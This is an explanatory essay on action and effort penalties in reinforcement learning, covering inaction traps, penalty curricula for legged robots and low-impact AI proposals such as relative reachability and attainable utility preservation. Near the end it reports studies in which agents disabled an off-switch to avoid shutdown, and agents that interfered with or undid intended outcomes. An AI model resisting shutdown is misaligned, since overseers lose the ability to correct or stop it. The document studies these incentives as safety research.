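A policy whose forces average zero still incurs an expected penalty of λσ² per step because its actions are random. If the algorithm can adjust σ, it can raise the return by exploring less. In Continuous Mountain Car, independent noise with σ = 0.3 incurs a penalty of about 9 over a full 999-step episode. Reducing the noise lowers this penalty immediately but makes the car less likely to find the flag.

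In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) compared Gaussian policies with two simpler kinds. A *bang-bang* policy can only push with full force in one direction or the other, and a *bang-off-bang* policy can also apply no force. They trained all three to swing up a pole on a cart, make a two-legged figure walk and make a four-legged one run.

The Gaussian, bang-bang and bang-off-bang policies performed similarly when rewards were frequent. When rewards were sparse and actions carried a quadratic penalty, the Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies ended with returns of zero, while the bang-bang policy solved the tasks. On the cart and walking tasks, all three had learned from sparse rewards without the penalty, so the penalty caused the other two policies to fail there.

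Bang-off-bang control differs from bang-bang control only in having a null action. Every full-force action has the same value of a², so a bang-bang agent receives the same penalty whatever it does. The action penalty in effect becomes a fixed penalty per step, which the agent can't reduce by giving up. The drawback is that the agent still receives the penalty after it has solved the task. For example, it can swing the pole upright but can't hold it there with small forces.

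Designers can get some of the benefit of both by starting with strong actions and adding gentler ones later. In *Growing Action Spaces* (2019), agents that had the finest set of forces from the start almost never found the goal and settled on minimising their action penalties. Agents that started with only the strongest forces found the goal but incurred large penalties. Agents whose range of forces grew during training found the goal early and then learned a slower route with smaller penalties. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) also reports that coarse control helps early exploration, and that action penalties increase this advantage.

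Another approach is to leave small actions free. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) describes a "dead problem", in which a simulated humanoid under a plain quadratic cost moved less and less as training went on. The remedy was to penalise only the part of each action above a threshold:

λ Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − k)²,

with, for example, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Exploration noise that stays below the threshold then costs nothing. But the motionless humanoid is not clear evidence of failed learning, because a large enough quadratic cost could also have made stillness optimal. The threshold would help in either case. If small forces use real energy, though, the new reward leaves out part of the true cost. Designers can also start with a low penalty and raise it during training, a method that is common in robotics.

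### Free waiting and penalised waiting

Algorithms that store value estimates can get stuck in inaction even without a shrinking σ. Suppose the corridor robot is again five paces from a parcel worth 10, with a penalty of 1 per action and none for waiting. It uses Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random.

The first time the robot steps forward from its starting point, it receives a reward of −1, and its estimate for that move drops below zero. The estimate for staying remains at zero, so the robot never steps forward from there again. It can therefore reach the parcel only on that first trip, and only if it tries "forward" before "back" at each of the next four positions. The probability of this is at most 1 in 16.

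Even reaching the parcel doesn't stop the robot from becoming inactive. This form of Q-learning passes credit back only one step at a time, so the reward raises the estimate only for the final step. The next episode begins at the starting point, where staying still has the highest estimate.

Designers usually make the agent pick a random action now and then. Suppose the robot picks randomly on one step in ten and has already tried every move. It will take the final pace by choice, but first it needs at least four random forward paces within the first 19 steps. That happens in fewer than one episode in 300.

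A learner can get stuck on a poor action even without a penalty. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives the example of a single choice between rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy learner whose estimates start at zero never tries the alternative if it happens to pick 0.1 first, so it fails half the time. An action penalty makes the null action attractive in the same way, because zero is the highest estimate once all the others are negative.

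A penalty on every step encourages the agent to act, because the estimate for waiting drops too. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used this effect to overturn an earlier conclusion that learning to reach a goal without prior knowledge often takes exponential time. They showed that a simple change to the initial estimates can also work.

Koenig and Simmons proved that when every action earns a reward of −1, the number of steps Q-learning needs to reach a goal grows at worst with the cube of the number of states. They also proved that no algorithm that starts without knowing where its actions lead can improve on that growth rate across all such tasks. They constructed state spaces with n states in which any such algorithm may need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or about 36,000 for 60 states.

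The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent either cannot wait or receives the same penalty for waiting as for moving.

In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat explain why an agent's initial value estimates matter. If every step that doesn't reach the goal gives the same reward r, an agent that never reaches the goal has a return of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the estimates start above that value, experience lowers them for the actions the agent tries, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. If they start at that value, the agent wanders at random at first, and if they start below it, the agent keeps returning to familiar places.

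With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the dividing line between optimistic and pessimistic starting estimates is −10, so zero is very optimistic. If the agent can wait without penalty, waiting has a value of exactly zero, so an agent that starts with estimates of zero never has a reason to stop waiting. Starting all the estimates at 5 would help. With a learning rate of α, waiting once would lower the estimate for waiting by 0.5α, while trying a move would lower the estimate for that move by 1.5α. The agent would still favour waiting at first, but it would keep going back to the moves.

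Optimism also helps agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) tested this on the task of swinging a pendulum upright. The optimistic agent plans for the best outcome that its uncertainty about the environment allows, and it could plan a successful swing after one episode. Plans that treated any one of its five learned models as correct earned a return of zero at that point. At an action penalty of 0.1, the best of those plans succeeded after ten episodes but not after five. At 0.2, none succeeded within ten.

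### A recent test with a safe place to stop

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. In one of their tasks, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Crossing the grid earns a reward of 1. They added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, in episodes of at most 128 steps.

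They treat the penalty for falling as leaving the best policy unchanged, because falls are avoidable. An agent that doesn't yet know the path would have to risk some falls, but without discounting, any episode that ends in success still has a positive return. Without the penalty, the five kinds of agent with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes, and an agent without memory succeeded in 6%. With the penalty, all six had an average success rate of zero over ten seeds.

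These agents kept moving, quite randomly, but only over tiles that carried no penalty. For the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero, and the episodes ran to the time limit. The error in the agents' value estimates was also close to zero, so a designer who looked only at that figure might think training had gone well.

A tiny reward for stepping back onto known tiles caused nearly the same failure, and the agents with memory succeeded in only 2% to 7% of episodes. The failure seems to depend on whether familiar behaviour looks better than exploring, either because exploring is penalised or because staying on known tiles earns a small reward.

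In another task, the agent has to remember an object and choose the matching branch at a junction. Performance did not collapse when the researchers penalised each move, and the best agent's success rate fell only from 86% to 79%. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of an equivalent state where the agent could settle without penalty.

On the invisible path, rewarding the agents for visiting new places restored learning. The two strongest kinds of agent recovered to between 55% and 59%, about what they reached with the same bonuses and no penalty. One bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, so the researchers concluded that a bonus can work without exceeding the penalty. But agents receive the smaller bonus only on first visits, so if 0.3 is an average over all steps, individual bonuses may still have exceeded the penalty when the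 agent tried something new.

Such bonuses can hurt performance when the reward already guides the agent well. When the researchers directly rewarded progress along the path, one of the two strongest agents succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with the larger bonus. Neither bonus is potential-based, so neither is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

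## What happens when robots are penalised for effort?

The agents in those experiments worked on small test tasks, but designers of walking robots have the same problem. They can't just drop the penalty, because robots trained without one tend to move violently. They usually train the robot in simulation, where a bad gait can't damage the hardware, and then copy the neural network onto the real machine.

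### Why designers penalise effort

A typical four-legged robot has twelve motors, three in each leg. Many times a second, the network sets a target angle for every joint, and a simple controller converts the gap between the target and actual angles into a turning force, or *torque*. Designers commonly penalise torque, joint speed and abrupt changes from one action to the next.

Optimal control theory explains the violence. Suppose a motor can apply any force a between −1 and 1, and each unit of force would add k to future reward at a given moment. If force affects the motion proportionally, the best action depends on the kind of action cost:

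| Action cost | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | Full force in whichever direction helps |
| λ times the size of the force | No force if k is smaller than λ in size, otherwise full force |
| λ times the force squared | A force of k/(2λ), up to the limit |

Seyde and colleagues derive the first two rows, and the third follows from setting the derivative of ka − λa² to zero. Without a cost, full force is optimal even when the benefit is tiny, so the motor keeps switching between its extremes. Only the squared cost makes the optimal force increase gradually with the benefit.

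Learned policies show the same pattern. On several standard simulated tasks without an action cost, Seyde and colleagues found that policies able to apply any force within the limits mostly applied forces near those limits. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart and included an action cost, the policy used full force for the swing and almost none while balancing. A real robot that constantly switches between extremes wears out faster and may become unstable.

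They also added penalties on the size and abruptness of actions to a simulated two-legged walker and a four-legged runner, training each version with several random seeds. The penalties made the motion gentler and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to faults such as delayed or noisy sensors. The four-legged robot also scored lower on the original reward. An action penalty stopped the robot in their tests with sparse rewards, but it can also make behaviour worse while the robot keeps moving.

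### Standing still on ANYmal

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a dog-sized 32 kg robot, to walk at a commanded speed. They report that low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural motion, while high penalties left the robot standing still, which they explain is already a good local optimum when motion is heavily penalised. They observed this in practice and don't support it with an experiment that varies the penalty.

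Training also begins close to standing, because ANYmal's network outputs joint positions and the untrained robot more or less holds its pose. If the network output torques directly, the untrained robot would fall over constantly. Standing is the nearest thing a legged robot has to a null action, although the motors still have to work to hold the body up.

Hwangbo and colleagues solved the problem with a *penalty curriculum*, which starts training with small penalties and raises them as the robot learns:

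1. They separate the cost for missing the commanded speed from all the other costs, such as those for torque and joint speed.
2. They multiply the other costs by a factor k, which starts at 0.3. The cost for missing the commanded speed keeps its full weight.
3. After each training iteration, they replace k with k^0.997. Since k lies between 0 and 1, this raises it slightly.
4. They scale the disturbances in the simulation by the same factor, so the task gets harder as the penalties grow.

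After j iterations, k equals 0.3 raised to the power 0.997ʲ. It rises to 0.41 after 100 iterations and 0.94 after 1,000, but never reaches 1. The starting value has to be low enough to keep the robot from settling into standing still. Designers can check this by watching the first 100 iterations. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that many other gradually rising schedules would work about as well.

The ten-decision example from the previous section shows why this helps. A learner that initially steps forward with probability 0.5 learns to stop doing so at an action cost of 0.01 but improves at 0.001. If the designer starts at 0.001 and raises the cost to 0.01 only after the probability passes 0.60, the learner still reaches the best policy.

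A curriculum can also hide a penalty that is too high. In the same example, an action penalty of 0.2 is twice the break-even level, so standing still is the best policy. But a learner that already steps forward every time would keep doing so, for a return of −1, because stepping forward slightly less often would lose more reward than it saved in penalties. A robot that still walks under the full penalties may therefore be stuck walking when standing still would score higher. The designer should check that walking scores more than standing under the final reward.

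### Active and efficient at once

On the real robot, Hwangbo and colleagues compared their trained network with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed by hand. Both followed the same randomly chosen speed commands for 30 seconds:

| | Trained network | Hand-designed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average torque | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |
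| Average error in speed | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |

The trained network used about 30% less torque and 20% less power, and it followed commands more accurately. A second network, trained for speed, reached 1.5 m/s, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2 m/s. The effort penalties did not prevent it from using the motors' maximum torque and maximum joint speed.

These measurements show that a penalised robot can be both active and efficient. It is unclear how much of the efficiency came from the penalties, because the two controllers also differ in almost every other way. Hwangbo and colleagues attribute the lower torque to the robot's straighter legs, a posture that would have made the robot fall much more often under the hand-designed controller.

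### A direct test of the curriculum

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a small, lightweight robot and noticed the same tendency to stand still. Standing satisfies several of the penalties at once, and it may not lose much of the task reward either. Their reward for following a command is proportional to

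exp(−‖commanded velocity − actual velocity‖²).

A robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.5 m/s collects 78% of the full tracking reward. It collects only about 11% when the command is 1.5 m/s, the fastest forward command in training. Training starts with slow commands, where standing still loses the least reward.

Aractingi and colleagues multiply all the penalties by a factor that rises linearly from 0 to 1, so at first the robot can follow the command in any manner it likes. Unlike Hwangbo and colleagues, they tested what the curriculum contributes, with three random seeds for each version:

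- With the curriculum, the robots followed commands best and also kept the penalties low.
- Without it, they kept the penalties low but followed commands poorly. Learning was slower and varied more between runs.
- Robots trained only to follow commands did so very well but ignored everything the penalties were meant to control.

This is much better evidence than a remark about tuning, but it has gaps. The plots show only rewards, so we can't tell how often the robots without a curriculum stood still. The paper also describes that version both as having no curriculum and as having no *reward* curriculum, so those robots may also have met rough ground earlier. This matters because introducing rough ground from the start was enough to spoil command-following even when the penalties still rose gradually.

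### How much effort penalty is too much?

Aractingi and colleagues also varied the weight on power use and then told the simulated robot to run forwards at 1.5 m/s. Their penalty estimates the watts lost to friction and to heat in the motors, so it measures something an owner would care about:

| Weight on power loss | Power (W) | Error in speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
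| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

A penalty weight of 3 cuts power by 38% and adds about 0.06 m/s to the error, which Aractingi and colleagues consider an attractive trade. They say that training fails at weights above 10, but even at 20 the robot was clearly still running, since standing still would have produced an error of about 1.5 m/s. Within this range, heavier penalties made the robot less accurate.

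The choice of what to penalise also matters. With the more common separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, the robot used 15.5 W with an error of 0.122 m/s. A single penalty on power loss, with a weight of 2, reduced this to 12.0 W with almost the same error (0.121 m/s). Penalising power loss directly can therefore save more energy for the same performance, and the designer has one weight to tune instead of three.

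### Standing or falling?

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a 12 kg robot called A1 to adapt quickly to new ground and new loads. Their reward pays for forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and subtracts penalties for work, jerky torques, joint speed and several other things. They borrowed the curriculum from Hwangbo and colleagues but started it ten times lower:

| Training iterations | Penalty factor, ANYmal | Penalty factor, A1 |
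|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The factor for A1 passes 0.9 after about 1,170 of the 15,000 iterations. The robot therefore starts with lighter penalties but spends more than 90% of its training under nearly full ones.

*RMA* gives two different accounts of a robot trained with full penalties from the start, although it is sometimes read as another report of a robot that stood still. In the main text the robot "learns to stay in place", but in the supplement it "learns to fall". Both are plausible. Standing avoids the penalties on joint movement, while falling ends the episode and so avoids all further penalties, as in the corridor with the open stairwell. The accompanying plot is from a training run that used the curriculum, so it can't show which happened without it.

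The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. A bonus for staying upright would discourage falling, but it would also reward a robot for standing still. Lower initial penalties help with both problems, which may be why the curriculum worked, whichever account is right.

Effort penalties encourage a learner to reduce the random variation in its actions, so Kumar and colleagues also stopped the standard deviation from falling below 0.2. They didn't test this limit separately from the curriculum.

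A robot can also stand still for reasons largely unrelated to the penalty. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the part of the network that senses changes in load and ground, the real robot rarely fell, but it stopped moving forward with payloads above 8 kg. With that part switched on, it walked with payloads of up to 12 kg. A designer who saw only that the robot had stopped might have blamed the effort penalties and lowered them unnecessarily.

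### Waiting until the last moment

Even a robot that has learned to walk can start walking too late. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) set the ANYmal robot a target between one and five metres away and allowed it six seconds to get there. They gave the task reward only during the last second, so that the robot could choose its own route and pace, but applied effort penalties throughout.

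With this reward, the robot learned to stand and wait, then run to the target at the last moment. It did so because discounting makes later penalties count for less. Suppose the robot has 30 time steps to make a trip of ten paces, with a penalty of 1 per pace and γ = 0.95. If it leaves at once, the discounted penalties add up to about 8.0. If it waits for 20 steps first, they add up to about 2.9. The task reward arrives at the same time in both cases, so waiting doesn't reduce it. Without discounting, the penalties would total 10 in both cases.

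This inaction comes from a mis-set reward, because delaying is the better policy under the discounted sum. More training would only teach the robot to time its sprint better. The owner gains nothing from the delay, since using energy five seconds later does not save any, and sprinting may use more than a steady walk.

Rudin and colleagues could not simply set γ to 1, because their learning algorithm needs discounting to stay stable. They added a *stalling penalty* instead:

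r_stall = −1 if the robot's speed is below 0.1 m/s and it is more than 0.5 m from the target, and 0 otherwise.

Both conditions have to hold, so the robot can still stop once it has arrived. The stalling penalty reverses the usual action penalty, because it penalises the robot for idleness. The rule is quite narrow, though, because it ignores the direction of movement, so a robot that wandered at 0.11 m/s would avoid the penalty. Rudin and colleagues describe the waiting and the remedy but don't compare robots trained with and without the stalling penalty.

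They also encouraged movement early in training with a bonus for heading towards the target, which they removed once the task reward reached half its maximum. A penalty curriculum instead starts with a lower penalty for moving, but both forms of help end before training does.

Rudin and colleagues compared three versions of the task reward, using the same effort penalties for each. In simulation, robots rewarded only for their final position could cross gaps of 1.2 m at least 95% of the time. Robots rewarded at every step for being near the target managed 0.65 m, and those rewarded for keeping to a commanded speed managed 0.15 m. Rudin and colleagues argue that a robot with a deadline can save effort without losing task reward, as long as it arrives in time. However, training with the final-position reward was less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail.

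Later designers kept the idea but changed the conditions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, penalise a robot that stands still more than two metres from its goal while facing the wrong way. They also reward fast movement towards the goal, so a robot that stands facing the goal avoids the penalty but misses this reward. Their penalties on torque and joint speed are tiny in normal use and rise steeply near the motors' limits, so they act almost as a limit on effort rather than a penalty on all of it. The real robot reached 3.1 m/s while avoiding obstacles.

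### Are penalty curricula still standard?

Recent designers still regularly use effort penalties, but they don't all phase them in the same way. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a newer version of ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The penalty for misplacing a foot, or for lifting one that should stay down, starts at zero. It rises with a difficulty level that goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages of the sequence in an episode and down when it completes fewer than five. Unlike the penalties on fixed schedules for ANYmal and A1, this one rises only once the robot is already moving well.

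The paper lists constant weights for the penalties on energy use, joint acceleration and abrupt actions, so the curriculum mainly phases in penalties for mistakes. The training setup also penalises stalling indirectly, because an episode ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, and it then loses the bonus it would have received for each further step it stayed upright.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, train a single network to control 50 different robots, including humanoids and six-legged machines. They penalise torque, joint speed, power and abrupt actions on every robot. Their curriculum gradually widens the range of body designs, from the standard version of each robot to versions with different masses, leg lengths and motor strengths. The paper is good evidence that effort penalties remain in use across many kinds of robot, but it doesn't settle whether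 designers still need to introduce the penalties gradually.

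## How do low-impact proposals measure change against doing nothing?

An effort penalty depends on how hard a robot's motors work, not on what the robot does to its surroundings. A robot could walk smoothly, waste no power and still knock over every vase in the room. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. Because nothing else in the room affects its reward, the robot may cause a lot of damage to save a single step.

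Because a designer can't list every kind of damage to forbid, Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising change in general. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one penalty might work for both. But a general penalty also applies to useful changes, including the one the designer built the robot to make.

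### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that dates from 2015, gave the idea a mathematical form. With λ for the penalty weight, their AI maximises

U = u − λR,

where u measures success at the task and R measures impact. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well.

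The baseline is a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To make that world a real possibility, the "on" signal would pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what it predicts if the signal gets through (event X) with what it predicts if the signal is blocked (event ¬X).

Any action rearranges atoms, so the two worlds always differ in some way. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that constraining a very capable AI would take millions or even billions of these facts. If V is one possible set of values for the whole list, the impact is

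R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

the largest change in the probability of any V. In a toy version, the list has one entry, whether a town's lights are on at midnight. If the probability is 0.99 without the AI and 0.95 with it, R is 0.04. The individual facts don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI could not take control of the world without disturbing some of them. The list must leave out facts too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, or merely being on would count as an impact.

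Armstrong and Levinstein saw that such an AI might do nothing. A designer could start with a λ so large that the AI stays idle, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a single small reduction might take the AI straight from idleness to dangerous behaviour, and there may be no safe value in between. If people notice that the AI has acted, the news could affect economic policy or later AI research, so the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

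One solution is to make an exception for the intended effect. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each considers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

### The baseline and the measure of deviation

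Amodei and colleagues first consider penalising the distance between the present state and the starting state. They reject this because the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. They then suggest comparing against what would happen if the agent stood still, though they warn that stopping suddenly is not always passive, for instance when the agent is carrying a heavy box. The measured change also depends on how the designer describes the state. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

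Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that the baseline and the measure of distance in an impact penalty are two separate choices. They write d(sₜ; s′ₜ) for how far the actual state at step t, sₜ, deviates from the baseline state, s′ₜ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same separation and note that most proposals in the literature use a penalty of this form.

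Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking a vase outweighs the step the agent would save by not walking around it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

### Three baselines

One option is to measure change from the starting state. In Krakovna and colleagues' *Sushi* environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi permanently changes the world from its starting state, so a penalty based on that state gives the agent a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *interference*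 for preventing changes that the agent did not cause.

With an *inaction* baseline, the designer instead compares the present with the state the world would be in if the agent had taken the null action since the start of the episode. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline causes a different problem in the *Vase* environment, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so keeping it safe counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode.

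Suppose deviation incurs a penalty of 1 per step and 15 steps remain. If the agent leaves the vase in safety, its return is 50 − 15 = 35. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, its return is 50 − 3 = 47. The agent gets a higher return by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken the null action instead of its most recent action. Taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty, when the agent does it. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would only incur another penalty.

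### Effects that come later

A comparison after a single step misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the vase is also broken in the stepwise baseline, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures, one from its actual state and one from the baseline state, with only null actions in both. Krakovna and colleagues compare the whole of the two futures by giving each state s a rollout value,

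RV(s) = (1 − γ)[V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is s itself, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing, and V is the value of a state for some purpose.

Let V be 1 while the agent can still have an intact vase and 0 once the vase is broken, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A vase on a shelf has a rollout value of 1. A vase on a belt that will break it in two steps has a rollout value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so putting it there incurs a penalty of 0.81. If the vase would take 20 steps to break, the penalty falls to about 0.12, because discounting gives later accidents less weight.

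Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. The one-step comparison makes disabling the switch look almost harmless, because the baseline is waiting one step and then disabling it anyway. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

### Relative reachability

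Once the designer has a baseline, they need a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's power to influence its surroundings. But a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

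Krakovna and colleagues instead ask which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, the maximum is over all policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability. (This R has nothing to do with Armstrong and Levinstein's.) If γᵣ = 1 and nothing is random, reachability is 1 for a state the agent can get to and 0 for one it can't.

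The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, d = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which penalises the agent if it can't get back to the baseline state s′ₜ. But any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability* averages the loss over every state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

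S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum is over every state s in S. The "max" means that only losses count, so one state becoming easier to reach doesn't make up for another becoming harder to reach.

For example, a robot can stand in two places in a room with two vases, each of which is either intact or broken. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. With γᵣ = 1, and an intact pair of vases in the baseline, the penalties are:

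| Vases broken | States the robot can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before, because breaking it rules out half of the states that remain. In a room with ten vases, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth only about 0.001. Relative reachability is therefore sensitive to the amount of damage, but less so as the damage mounts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might help with this problem too.

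If γᵣ is below 1, the impact penalty includes a small action penalty, because even harmless movement is penalized. Suppose a robot in an empty room with two positions, A and B, moves from A to B, with γᵣ = 0.9. Compared with staying at A, the reachability of A falls from 1 to 0.9. B becomes easier to reach, but only decreases in reachability count. The penalty is therefore the average of 0.1 and 0, or 0.05.

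### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability treats all states alike. Turner and colleagues measure the agent's ability to pursue a set of *auxiliary* goals, each of which has its own reward function Rᵢ. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the null action,

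PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is now the task reward and each sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The division by SCALE is there because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. Doubling all of them would double PENALTY without changing anything that matters.

Suppose a robot stands next to a vase that blocks its way, with a window four steps straight ahead. One auxiliary goal pays 1 for picking up the vase and the other pays 1 for reaching the window. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, the weight that Turner and colleagues use by default, the robot's options are:

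| Action | Value for the vase goal | Value for the window goal | PENALTY / SCALE | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| Step aside | 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 0.729 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Staying still delays both goals by one step, so the value for the window is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Walking through the vase makes the first goal impossible and brings the window closer, and both changes add to the penalty. Stepping aside breaks nothing but still incurs a penalty, because it puts both goals one step further away. The penalty for such a step is λ(1 − γ), which is 0.067 here but only about 0.003 at γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues likewise report that low discount factors penalize movement substantially.

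AUP penalises gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from resisting shutdown. An agent that avoids being switched off can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage resistance. Krakovna and colleagues tested relative-reachability and attainable-utility penalties with the inaction baseline. Agents penalised only for losses disabled an off-switch, while those also penalised for gains left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

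The auxiliary goals don't have to include the designer's real goal. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one environment five were enough to prevent the side effect. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this approach. It has one auxiliary goal for reaching each state, and it penalizes only losses.

### Which agents interfered and which undid their work?

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, using 20 random seeds per combination:

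| Baseline | Did agents take the sushi off the belt? | Did agents put the vase back on the belt? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with relative reachability and attainable utility; no, with unreachability | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes, with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

With the unreachability penalty, the agent avoided interference because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. Unreachability also failed with every baseline in Leike and colleagues' gridworld, where a box blocks the way. Pushing the box to a recoverable position and jamming it into a corner both incurred the full penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and jammed it.

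Some agents with the inaction baseline left the vase in safety. If γᵣ = 1 and the penalty counts only lost access to states, an agent that has saved the vase incurs no penalty and has nothing to undo, because it can still put the vase back and break it.

The penalties clearly caused the interference and offsetting. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi environment and 0.98 in the Vase environment. Relative reachability lowered the Sushi score to 0 when used with the starting-state baseline, and the Vase score to 0 when used with discounting and the inaction baseline. A badly chosen penalty weight doesn't explain these results, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight λ, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best. They chose it using a hidden score of what the designer wanted, though, so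 the successful combinations had help that a designer would not normally have.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests. With the starting-state baseline, their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back. The version that combined a stepwise baseline, inaction rollouts and a penalty for both gains and losses passed all five tests. The environments were tiny and built to expose particular incentives, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. The tests show that these incentives exist, but not how often they would cause trouble in a real building.

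### Why the null action is free

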